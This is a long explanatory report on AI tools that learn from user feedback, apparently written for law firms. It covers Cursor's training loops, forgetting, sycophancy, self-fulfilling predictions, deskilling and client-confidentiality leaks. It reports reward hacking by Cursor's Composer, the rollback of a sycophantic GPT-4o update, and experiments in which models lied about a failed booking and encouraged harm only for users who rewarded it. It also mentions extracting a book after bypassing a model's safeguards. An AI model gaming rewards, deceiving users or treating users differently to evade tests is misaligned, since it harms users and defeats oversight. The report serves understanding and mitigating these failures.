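Here s is the state of the programmer's code and a is the model's action. The gradient is the change in the weights that would most quickly make that action more likely. An accepted suggestion moves the weights in that direction, and a rejected one moves them a third as far in the opposite direction. The formula is valid only if the actions came from the model being updated. After an update, the old records come from the previous version of the model, so Cursor releases each new checkpoint to users and collects fresh reactions.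 Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, a model that carries out longer requests by reading files, running commands and editing code. Jackson and colleagues give these steps:

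1. Cursor collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current checkpoint.
2. It converts users' responses into rewards.
3. It calculates an update to all the model's weights.
4. It runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint and starts again.

A full cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data fresh. It needs a huge volume of data because users' reactions are a noisy signal.

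Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. The model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without error margins, the number of users or the length of the test, and does not say whether the first two changes are relative. With Cursor's traffic, even a 2% change could be well outside chance variation, but outsiders cannot check this.

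The loop also produced reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. An invalid call on a task that the model was likely to fail therefore avoided a negative reward, and training made such calls more common. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as negative examples.

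In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of the reward depended on its edits and it could not be penalised for code it did not write. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward would eventually have made asking worse than editing, and the rate of editing would have fallen steeply without intervention. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate. A reward of zero for doing nothing produces the intended restraint in Tab, but Composer's users had asked for work, and a similar neutral option let the model avoid doing it.

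Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to sustain with real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code will object, and each hack then serves as a bug report. This depends on users noticing the fault. Feedback on Composer usually arrives within an hour, and Cursor expects it to become rarer but clearer as tasks get longer.

### Forgetting and its remedies

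A model uses many of the same weights for different kinds of work, so an update that improves its contracts can damage its answers on tax or its ability to follow instructions. Training by imitation does not penalise this damage, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measure that would predict it. They trained dozens of versions of a model with 3 billion weights on maths, science questions or tool use, some by imitation and others by a reward for correct answers. As the models improved at the new task, scores on unrelated tasks hardly changed in those trained with rewards but fell substantially in those trained by imitation.

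The best predictor was how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over possible answers of π₀(answer) × log [π₀(answer) / π(answer)]

If the original model chooses "must" and "shall" equally often and training shifts this to 70% and 30%, the divergence is 0.09. At 90% and 10%, it is 0.51. The divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment. Reward training stays close to the original model because it strengthens answers the model already gives, while imitation can pull the model towards any style the examples have. In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues constructed the set of correct examples that required the smallest shift. Imitating those caused even less forgetting than training on rewards.

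An edited draft consists mostly of the model's own words, so imitating it should change the model less than imitating a contract a lawyer wrote from scratch, though this inference needs testing.

One remedy is replay, which mixes older material into the new training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying data from a model's original training greatly reduces forgetting. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) measured a more than sevenfold reduction on average, with no loss of learning on the new task. Replay can also improve performance on the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), Kotha and Liang added general text to the fine-tuning of models with 8 billion weights. Success at navigating websites rose by 4.5%, and accuracy on questions in Basque rose by 2%.

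Developers who fine-tune someone else's model often lack its original training data and have to use a substitute. *Replay on Demand* (2026) describes a method that detects which text the model has become worse at predicting and replays more of it. With a substitute dataset, the method still reduced forgetting substantially, but it was less reliable at identifying which skills had declined, especially in reasoning. The method can détect only losses that affect predictions of the replayed text, so a firm that replays only contracts may not notice that its model has become worse at litigation memos.

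Another remedy adds a penalty for changing important weights. Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced the best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, in 2017:

total error = error on the new task + λ × sum of [importance × (new weight − old weight)²]

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. If one weight has an importance of 10 and another 0.1, moving each by 0.5 adds 2.5 and 0.025 to the penalty, respectively, before multiplying by λ. Training therefore tends to change the weights that matter least to earlier tasks. To estimate importance, the developer needs examples of the skills to be preserved, so the method has the same coverage problem as replay. Shenfeld and colleagues regard the method as an approximate way to keep the KL divergence small.

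Removing an adapter restores the original model, so any damage is reversible, but an adapter can affect every answer while it is in use. The replay study just mentioned found very significant forgetting with standard adapters, and *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) found that both adapters and full fine-tuning damaged other skills when a model learned single facts. That paper tests an alternative called sparse memory, which gives the model a large store of extra weights and changes only a small part of it for each new piece of material. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026) compared all three methods on medical exam questions, using a very small model. Full fine-tuning raised the score by 5.4 percentage points, an adapter by 4.6 and sparse memory by 2.5, but sparse memory disturbed the model's other abilities least.

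The last remedy is to train on the model's own current outputs, as Cursor does. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that training with rewards causes less forgetting than training by imitation, and they traced the difference to the use of the model's own outputs. They suggest that slightly outdated outputs may be good enough, in which case a developer would not need to release a new checkpoint every few hours.

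A law firm usually has good examples but no reliable reward. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for this situation. One copy of the model answers a request unaided. A second copy, the teacher, is given the same request with an expert's example and assigns its own probabilities to the words of the first copy's answer. Training then moves the first copy's probabilities towards the teacher's, so the model learns from the expert's example using text it generated itself.

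Plain imitation can harm the skill it is meant to teach. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a reasoning model to imitate medical answers that did not include the experts' reasoning. Its accuracy on medical questions fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, and its responses became about 30% shorter. Self-distillation on the same data raised accuracy to 43.7%. Lawyers' finished drafts rarely show their reasoning either, so imitating them could cause the same problem. Self-distillation took about four times as long as imitation, and it did worse than imitation with a model of 3 billion weights, which was too weak to make good use of the examples.

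In the same study, a model learned three skills in turn without losing the earlier ones. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) made a similar claim for a related method, SDPO, in which the teacher sees feedback on the answer. On one coding task, SDPO balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO, a common method that rewards each answer as a whole.

*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result over a longer sequence. Wang and colleagues trained a model on maths, science, tool use and coding, in that order. SDPO raised the maths score from 33% to 56% in the first stage, but it had fallen back to 34% by the end. The tool-use score ended at 10%, down from 49% before any training. A version with a fast-changing teacher collapsed after the third stage. GRPO gained less in the maths and science stages but finished above the original model in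 every category. Wang and colleagues explain that SDPO corrects every word, so it also reinforces the teacher's quirks and mistakes, while GRPO gives each answer a single score.

The two findings on SDPO can both hold, since one covers a single task and the other a sequence of four. A tool that learns from its users is more like the sequence. Training a model on its own outputs does not guarantee that it keeps old skills, and the model in Kongsilp's nightly runs also got worse at tasks it was not trained on. Wang and colleagues found the largest losses on tasks moderately similar to the training material. If the same pattern holds in law, a firm that trains on consumer contracts should test commercial contracts especially carefully.

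### Harvey, Alexi and firms' own documents

Harvey's first model of its own, Tenet, does not learn from its users. Harvey announced it in August 2026 as a research preview, built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI has made public. Harvey trained an adapter on about 1,750 simulated legal tasks. Each task contains a short request written as if by a partner, a file of client documents, and a marking scheme with an average of 50 pass-or-fail criteria. Another language model marks the work. The reward combines the share of criteria met with the number of legal issues solved, adds a bonus for perfect work and slightly favours shorter documents. The training material came from synthetic, public and expert-written data, and Harvey says it used no customer data.

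Fireworks AI, which supplied the training platform, reports that Tenet met every criterion on 19.7% of held-out tasks in Harvey's own benchmark, compared with 10.8% for Kimi K3. On contract tasks the figures were 11.3% and 9.3%, a difference of about one task in a test set of 50. On an outside benchmark of corporate legal work, Tenet scored 74.0% against a published 58.8% for Kimi K3. More than half of that gap comes from the surrounding software, because Kimi K3 scored 67.5% when Harvey ran it on Harvey's system. Tenet showed no significant loss on tests of legal knowledge.

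In September, The Next Web's *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* reported that Harvey fine-tunes models on historical documents that law firms provide, which seems to conflict with the statement about customer data. The sentence cites no source and does not mention Tenet. Harvey's denial covers the training described in its announcement, which also includes the goal of letting firms build their own specialised models. The most likely explanation is that the two statements concern different models, a shared one trained without customer data and separate ones that individual firms choose to have trained on their files. The announcement does not confirm this, so a customer should ask which models its documents train and who can use them.

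Alexi, another legal software company, advertises a dedicated environment for each firm. According to its *Active Learning* page, the environment fine-tunes models on the firm's data, terminology and style, and improves with feedback from only that firm's lawyers. The page calls every query, draft and review a "verified signal", although a query does not verify anything and a lawyer can approve a bad draft. It gives no measurements. A buyer also cannot tell how often a correction changes the model's weights, because the page lists a knowledge graph, reuse of precedents and a growing knowledge base, all of which can be kept outside the model.

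### Are notes enough?

A model can use new facts from notes about as well as facts it was trained on, if the system finds the right note. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a model on natural disasters that happened after its original training. In one condition, the system always supplied the correct article with the question. In the others, the model had to answer from its weights alone.

| How the model got the facts | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
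| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct article supplied | 91% | 100% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Imitation of written answers | 80% | 80% |
| Training on the articles as plain text | 9% | 7% |

Real systems do not always find the correct article. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) notes that external storage allows quick updates without forgetting, but depends heavily on retrieval quality.

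The argument for changing weights is that retrieval and prompting adapt a model's behaviour without giving it lasting new abilities, as Shenfeld and colleagues point out. Li and colleagues provide some support. On new requests, their smaller model scored 49.2 with no memory, but its average with each of four memory systems was lower, between 43.0 and 47.5. The larger model showed the same pattern. But models trained by imitation or on preferences also scored below the untrained model, so this supports selecting lessons carefully more than it supports changing weights. Tablan and colleagues, who argue for using notes, got large gains on repeated tasks but saw little benefit on tasks the model had not yet tried.

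Harvey and a company called Engram trained a model to store a firm's knowledge partly in its weights and partly in structured notes. The model completed nearly 10% more searches for precedents and used 58% fewer tokens. The firm was simulated with synthetic client matters, and Harvey does not report how much the notes and the weights each contributed to the gain.

The choice between notes and training should depend on what the correction contains. Northgate's preference for "must" fits in a sentence, applies to one client and may change next year, so it belongs in a note. Knowing when to ask a question or how to search a large file is hard to describe in a sentence, and a model needs many examples to learn it. A firm can start with notes and consider training only for faults that persist even when the model has the right note in its context. Notes also remain useful when the vendor replaces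 the underlying model, whereas an adapter works only with the model it was trained on.

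## When feedback teaches the wrong thing

When Cursor's coding model learned to avoid penalties by asking questions, a falling rate of edits revealed the problem. Some faults are harder to notice because they improve the figures that a vendor watches. A tool may learn to please its users, or its predictions may create the records that appear to confirm them. Experts who rely on a tool may also get worse at checking it. All this can happen while every user acts in good faith. (Deliberately harmful feedback needs different defences.)

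### Learning to please

A model is sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

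OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals that score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings average 0.6 for the frank answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If users' ratings make up a share *w* of the total reward, then

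frank answer = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.6w = 0.8 − 0.2w

flattering answer = 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer earns more reward once *w* exceeds 0.4. Two changes that each raise *w* by 0.25 would therefore look harmless in separate tests, but together they would make flattery the better strategy.

The results of OpenAI's automated tests before the release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it. The A/B test was poor evidence about sycophancy because it measured the same approval that the training had rewarded.

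The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI now calls the release the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, to give testers' impressions more weight, and to announce even small updates. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which helps only where users eventually find out that an answer was bad.

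A model can also learn to treat some users worse than others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a model with 8 billion weights on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the model reported the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist. Some wanted encouragement to take drugs or use violence, and the model learned to give it to them.

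Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users from clues in their background and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, it scored no differently from the original model.

Two remedies worked only in part. Adding safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, improved the model's test scores but did little to change its behaviour with therapy users. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another model stopped the booking model from lying, but the booking model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

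All the users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. They found the same pattern with a model of 27 billion weights, and they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models misled real people in lower-stakes tasks. They point out that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge its answers, whereas users reveal a lot about themselves. They expect the problem to be worse if each user has a separate adapter.

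*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces the bias from people's comparisons of answers, which can favour agreement, to the reward a developer derives from those comparisons, and then to the model, where training strengthens it. The paper proposes a constraint that stops training from increasing the model's agreement with users' stated positions while otherwise changing the result as little as possible. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a test of 11 models that, in 48% of cases, supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user had taken.

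In legal work, a draft can be sycophantic without praising the lawyer if it plays down a weakness in her case. Suppose the lawyer in the supply dispute believes that the contract gives the supplier no excuse for late delivery, and asks for a memo on this. One draft opens with an appeal decision that goes against her view. Another mentions the decision in a footnote and explains why it probably doesn't apply. She rewrites the first draft and accepts the second, so any training method that rewards acceptance or penalises editing will favour the second. Her case still has the weakness, and she may not learn of it until her opponent raises it.

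A slant of this kind could also affect only some lawyers. If the tool slants half of the memos it writes for 2% of the lawyers in a firm of 500, or ten people, and all the lawyers request the same number of memos, 1% of the firm's memos are slanted. A random sample of 100 memos would have a 37% chance of containing no slanted memos.

Lawyers might resist this better than most users, since they expect opponents to attack their arguments and can check citations. But the GPT-4o ratings came from ChatGPT's users in general, and Williams and colleagues simulated their users, so neither case shows how often lawyers would reward a memo for agreeing with them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a finding that models reliably become sycophantic when a user states an opinion, and that claiming to be an expert makes almost no difference. If so, a lawyer who reveals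 her theory gets about as much agreement as anyone else and has only her own judgment to protect her.

### Predictions that create their own evidence

Learning from outcomes can seem safer than learning from approval, since a claim fails in court whether or not anyone likes the result. But the tool may have contributed to the failure. Suppose a firm uses a tool to predict which of its clients' claims will fail:

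1. The tool wrongly predicts that a sound claim will fail.
2. The firm puts fewer hours into it.
3. The claim fails because nobody prepared it properly.
4. The firm's records show a correct prediction.
5. The next version trains on these records and becomes more confident that similar claims will fail.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) name this kind of result in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. Invented figures show why the usual measures don't detect it. Of 1,000 claims, 200 would fail even with normal preparation. The tool flags 300, of which 140 would fail anyway and 160 would succeed with normal preparation.

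| | Lawyers ignore the tool | Half of the 160 sound claims fail | All 160 fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims that fail | 200 | 280 | 360 |
| Precision: flagged claims that fail | 47% | 73% | 100% |
| Recall: failures that the tool flagged | 70% | 79% | 83% |

The tool makes the same predictions in every column. It appears more accurate in the last two only because the firm loses more claims it could have won.

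*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) simulated this process with about 31,000 records from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital patients. The models predicted which intensive-care patients would die within 48 hours. The researchers updated each model on one year's data, tested it on the next year's, and repeated this over about two decades. Whenever a model wrongly predicted a death, the simulation recorded one, as if doctors had stopped treatment and given only palliative care. This is a worst case, because real doctors would reject some of the predictions. The models' performance deteriorated over time, but a hospital that measured it against the altered records could have found it stable or improving.

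The false-alarm rate made a large difference. When Adam and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best initial balance of precision and recall, the model raised a false alarm for 19% of the patients who would have survived. A stricter cut-off reduced this to 9% and gave better results on average after the first few years. When false alarms were common, performance fell more in models with more layers, because they fitted the wrong labels more closely.

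Human correction did more than reduce the number of errors in the data. A model with a false-alarm rate of 20% deteriorated less when corrections kept half of its errors out of the records than a model with a rate of 10% and no corrections, although both began with about the same number of falsely recorded deaths. Adam and colleagues explain that a stricter cut-off removes only borderline errors, while random corrections also remove errors the model made with high confidence.

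Correct predictions can make the training data misleading too. If a warning leads a doctor to save a patient, the record shows dangerous symptoms followed by survival, and the next version of the model learns that these symptoms are less dangerous than they are. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this with a model that predicted deaths after admission to intensive care. They divided the records into ten periods, trained the model on one, changed some outcomes in the next to simulate the effect of its warnings, and then retrained it.

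Even when only 5% of correct warnings saved a patient, one retraining reduced the model's chance of ranking a random patient who died above a random survivor from 82% to 74%. False alarms rose from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors. The results varied a lot between periods, so averages are more reliable. Over all the periods, false alarms averaged 40 per 100 survivors when no warnings succeeded, 52 when 5% did and 59 when half did. The simulation also recorded deaths for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated safe, to represent neglect, so successful warnings may not explain the whole decline.

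Vaid and colleagues found that one model can also damage another's data. They simulated alerts for kidney injury, which can be fatal, and trained a separate model to predict deaths. The more deaths the alerts prevented, the lower the second model's precision was across its range of recall. Similarly, a tool that helps a firm settle weak claims early changes the data for any tool that predicts the results of court trials.

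Replacing a successful tool can therefore be risky. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, show that a new risk score can be miscalibrated if it learned from people whom the old score had already helped. The problem arises with SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that family doctors could already see version 3 of the score, and might act on it, while version 4 was being developed. If they had kept a group of patients out of hospital, the new version might rate that group as low-risk, and the doctors might then stop helping those patients.

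Real outcomes can still correct a tool, particularly when its predictions do not affect them. For example, a drafting tool's prediction does not affect whether a court has overruled a precedent. In medicine, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model on six years of emergency-department records. The model's accuracy was 85.9% with retraining every six months and 83.0% without retraining. Retraining every three months was no better than every six. Because the test used past cases, no doctor had acted on the model's predictions. The result supports retraining when conditions change for reasons other than those predictions, but it does not test the feedback loop.

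The most direct remedy is to include cases that people decided without the tool. Suppose each retraining adds an error of δ, and the new version also inherits the old error from every example that the tool influenced. If a share *h* of the examples are independent of the tool, then

next error = δ + (1 − h) × current error

The error levels off at δ / h. If δ is 1 percentage point, the error stops growing at 5 points when a fifth of the examples are independent, and at 20 points when a twentieth are. With no independent examples, it keeps growing. Real errors are less regular than this, but the formula shows why even a modest share of independent examples is valuable.

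This is easy when judging whether a document is relevant, because the lawyer can decide before she sees the score. It is harder when predicting whether claims will fail, because the firm has to prepare some low-scoring claims as usual to learn how they would have turned out. In medicine, withholding a useful warning could harm a patient.

Vaid and colleagues tested two alternatives that don't require withholding anything. One adds a note to the record when someone acts on a prediction, and the other leaves those patients out of the training data. In the retraining simulation, these methods mostly restored precision but not the false-alarm rate. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* lists this among the problems that still need better methods.

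### Accepting wrong suggestions

A tool can change how carefully an expert works, although most of the examples so far have treated her ability as fixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical research on this. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

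| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers answered wrongly more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The figures don't show how readers would have done without suggestions. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, much more often than real products are, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

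A tool can also mislead an expert by failing to flag a problem. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without it and 39% with it. A contract-review tool that highlights risky clauses could have the same effect if lawyers read the unmarked clauses less carefully.

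Warning people about the problem may not be enough. Researchers gave 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI either ordinary suggestions from a language model or suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The doctors who received the errors reasoned less accurately. Since all the doctors had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped. People can over-rely on human advice too. In another study, wrong advice did about as much harm when doctors thought it came from a human expert. But a shared tool can repeat a mistake across a whole firm, while a human adviser's mistake usually reaches only a few colleagues.

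### Losing skill

Experts who rely on a tool may do worse without it. The main evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to mark possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

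Chance alone would not easily explain the drop, which has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the study didn't randomly assign examinations to the two periods. Sánchez notes that seasonal changes, longer-term trends or a different mix of patients could account for some of the drop. For example, doctors may have used AI for the patients most likely to have adenomas. The study also can't show whether the loss would last.

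In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
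| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only statistically significant change was that inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, their results before and after that period were almost the same.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. Their study could have missed a small effect, since three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The Polish case is more relevant to a law firm, because lawyers who use a tool for some of their work will usually keep using it.

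There is also some evidence that training with AI helps beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies on their own. The study covered only six doctors and used existing records.

### How weaker checking affects the next update

When the lawyer in the earlier drafting example caught half as many defects, the share of lessons that were faulty rose from 9% to 15%. Over-reliance also weakens some of the safeguards against faulty lessons.

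One safeguard is to ask for a second opinion only when the tool and the lawyer disagree, but this misses errors that the lawyer accepts from the tool. Suppose the tool misclassifies 100 documents, and a lawyer working without it would have classified 80 of them correctly. All 80 would go to a second reviewer. If the lawyer sees the tool's answers and follows them on half of those 80, only 40 go to the second reviewer, and the other 40 enter the training data as errors on which the tool and the lawyer agreed. A second reviewer who has also seen the tool's answer may miss the same errors.

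When users accept suggestions more readily, they can also end up seeing more of them. If Cursor's users become less critical, more suggestions pass the 25% threshold in the earlier example even though their quality has not improved. The users then have more to check, and the vendor sees no sign of a problem in the acceptance rate.

AI assistance can still improve results enough to justify some loss of skill. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI reduced their reading by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

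If a clinic gained those 14 percentage points with AI and lost 6 without it, as in Poland, it would find more adenomas overall as long as it used AI in at least 30% of examinations. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different clinics and the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from AI. Finding more polyps is also not always useful. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that removals of hyperplastic polyps rose by 39%, which may add cost and worry without preventing cancer, and notes that long-term data on deaths are still lacking.

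The benefit may be smaller in open-ended work. In a trial with 50 doctors, those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnoses and those who could not scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that a marked spot on an image is easy to check, while checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. If that is right, lawyers should benefit more from a tool that points to a suspicious clause than from one that writes a finished opinion.

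### How each failure shows

A sycophantic tool gives different assessments of the same facts depending on what the user wants. To test for this, a lawyer can give the tool the same file twice, once as counsel for the buyer and once as counsel for the supplier, and ask for the chance of winning each time. If the tool gives each side a 65% chance, at least one estimate is wrong. Since a tool can treat users differently, the firm should repeat the test with individual lawyers' notes and settings.

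When predictions create their own evidence, the tool appears more accurate in cases where people saw its predictions than in similar cases where they didn't. In the example of the failed claims, its measured precision would be 73% in the first group and 47% in the second. When successful warnings have distorted the records, the tool appears less accurate in the cases where people saw its predictions, and a retrained version starts giving lower risk scores to the kinds of cases that people used to rescue.

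When experts stop checking a tool's suggestions, they make fewer corrections, but an independent reviewer who can't see the suggestions finds as many errors in the finished work as before. A fall in corrections alone doesn't show that experts have stopped checking, because the tool may have improved.

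## Keeping client information and user influence within bounds

When a shared tool learns from its users, information from one client's work can reach people who work for another client, and one person's corrections can change what everyone else receives. The harm in both cases depends on how widely the tool applies what it learns.

Suppose Northgate is secretly negotiating to buy a rival furniture chain. Its lawyer changes a draft lease so that Northgate can end it in June, and tells the tool to do the same in future "because the purchase closes in June". Another team at her firm advises a second bidder for the same chain. The firm has put an ethical wall between the teams to keep each client's information from the people working for the other.

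| Where the lesson applies | Who could learn of the purchase | Whose work a bad lesson could spoil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of one lawyer's work | Her other clients, if the reason slips into their drafts | Her own |
| One case | People on the case, who already know | That case's |
| The whole firm | The team advising the second bidder | Every client's |
| All the vendor's customers | Other firms, including those acting against Northgate | Every customer's |

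Tying a note to the case instead of to one lawyer keeps it from being used in her work for other clients, even though a note that follows only her may seem safer than one a team shares.

### What trained weights can reveal

A language model can reproduce a passage from its training material word for word, but it has to produce the right token many times in a row. If each correct token has a probability of 80%, the chance of reproducing 50 tokens is 0.8⁵⁰, or about 1 in 70,000. At 99% per token, the chance is 61%. Training raises these probabilities, and repeated training on the same text can raise them a lot.

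Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that even the largest models they tested had not memorised most books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel so thoroughly that the researchers could use it to generate nearly all of the book from its opening words. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested commercial products with the same book. They recovered 77% of it almost verbatim from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 96% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing Claude's safeguards, but only 4% from GPT-4.1. All of these models have since been replaced.

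A model is more likely to memorize text that is repeated in training. Although a client's lease doesn't appear in the training material many times, as a famous novel probably does, developers often run a small fine-tuning set through the model several times, and a firm's files may hold a dozen nearly identical drafts of one lease. Removing duplicates before training reduces this risk.

A model can also reveal a fact without copying any text. If it learned about Northgate's purchase as thoroughly as the model in the earlier experiment learned about recent disasters, it could answer questions about the purchase from the second bidder's lawyers using its weights alone. A filter that looks for copied sentences would miss the answer.

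### Notes that turn up in the wrong case

Notes leak in a simpler way. If both teams' notes are in one pool, the system may retrieve the Northgate note when working on the second bidder's lease, because the two tasks are similar. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites Mudgal and colleagues, who traced disclosure between users to this kind of pooled retrieval.

*GateMem* (2026) tests whether a model can keep such a pool under control by itself. It simulates shared assistants in medicine, offices, education and households. Its 91 long scenarios average 13 people each, who add facts, change permissions and ask for deletions. At a total of 2,218 points, someone asks the assistant a question, and the assistant has the asker's identity and the access rules. Some questions come from people entitled to the answer, some from people who are not, and some concern deleted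 facts. The table gives the office results for GPT-5.4.

| How the assistant remembers | Right answers to people entitled to them | Failures to protect restricted facts | Failures to protect deleted facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole history in the model's input | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% |
| Retrieval of relevant passages | 74.0% | 29.8% | 9.5% |
| Retrieval that takes account of access rules | 76.0% | 19.9% | 6.3% |
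| Mem0, a dedicated memory system | 40.3% | 16.4% | 14.4% |

A failure here means that the assistant revealed the fact or did not take the required action, such as refusing. The test combines the three measures by multiplying them:

overall score = right answers × (1 − restricted failures) × (1 − deleted failures)

With the whole history, the score is 0.896 × 0.661 × 0.955, or 57%. Retrieval with access rules also scores 57%, because it protects more but answers less. In the medical scenarios, this kind of retrieval reduced the share of correct answers from 65% to 37%. In one case, it wrongly refused to show a pharmacist a patient's current medication.

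Indirect requests for restricted facts caused more of the medical failures than direct ones. In one example, a relative asked whether a patient's chart was the dermatology one or the one for a sexually transmitted infection. One system labelled its reply as redacted but still confirmed which chart it was. The questions were designed to find weaknesses, so ordinary users would see fewer failures. But a firm cannot rely on a model as its ethical wall if the model fails a fifth of such questions even when given the access rules.

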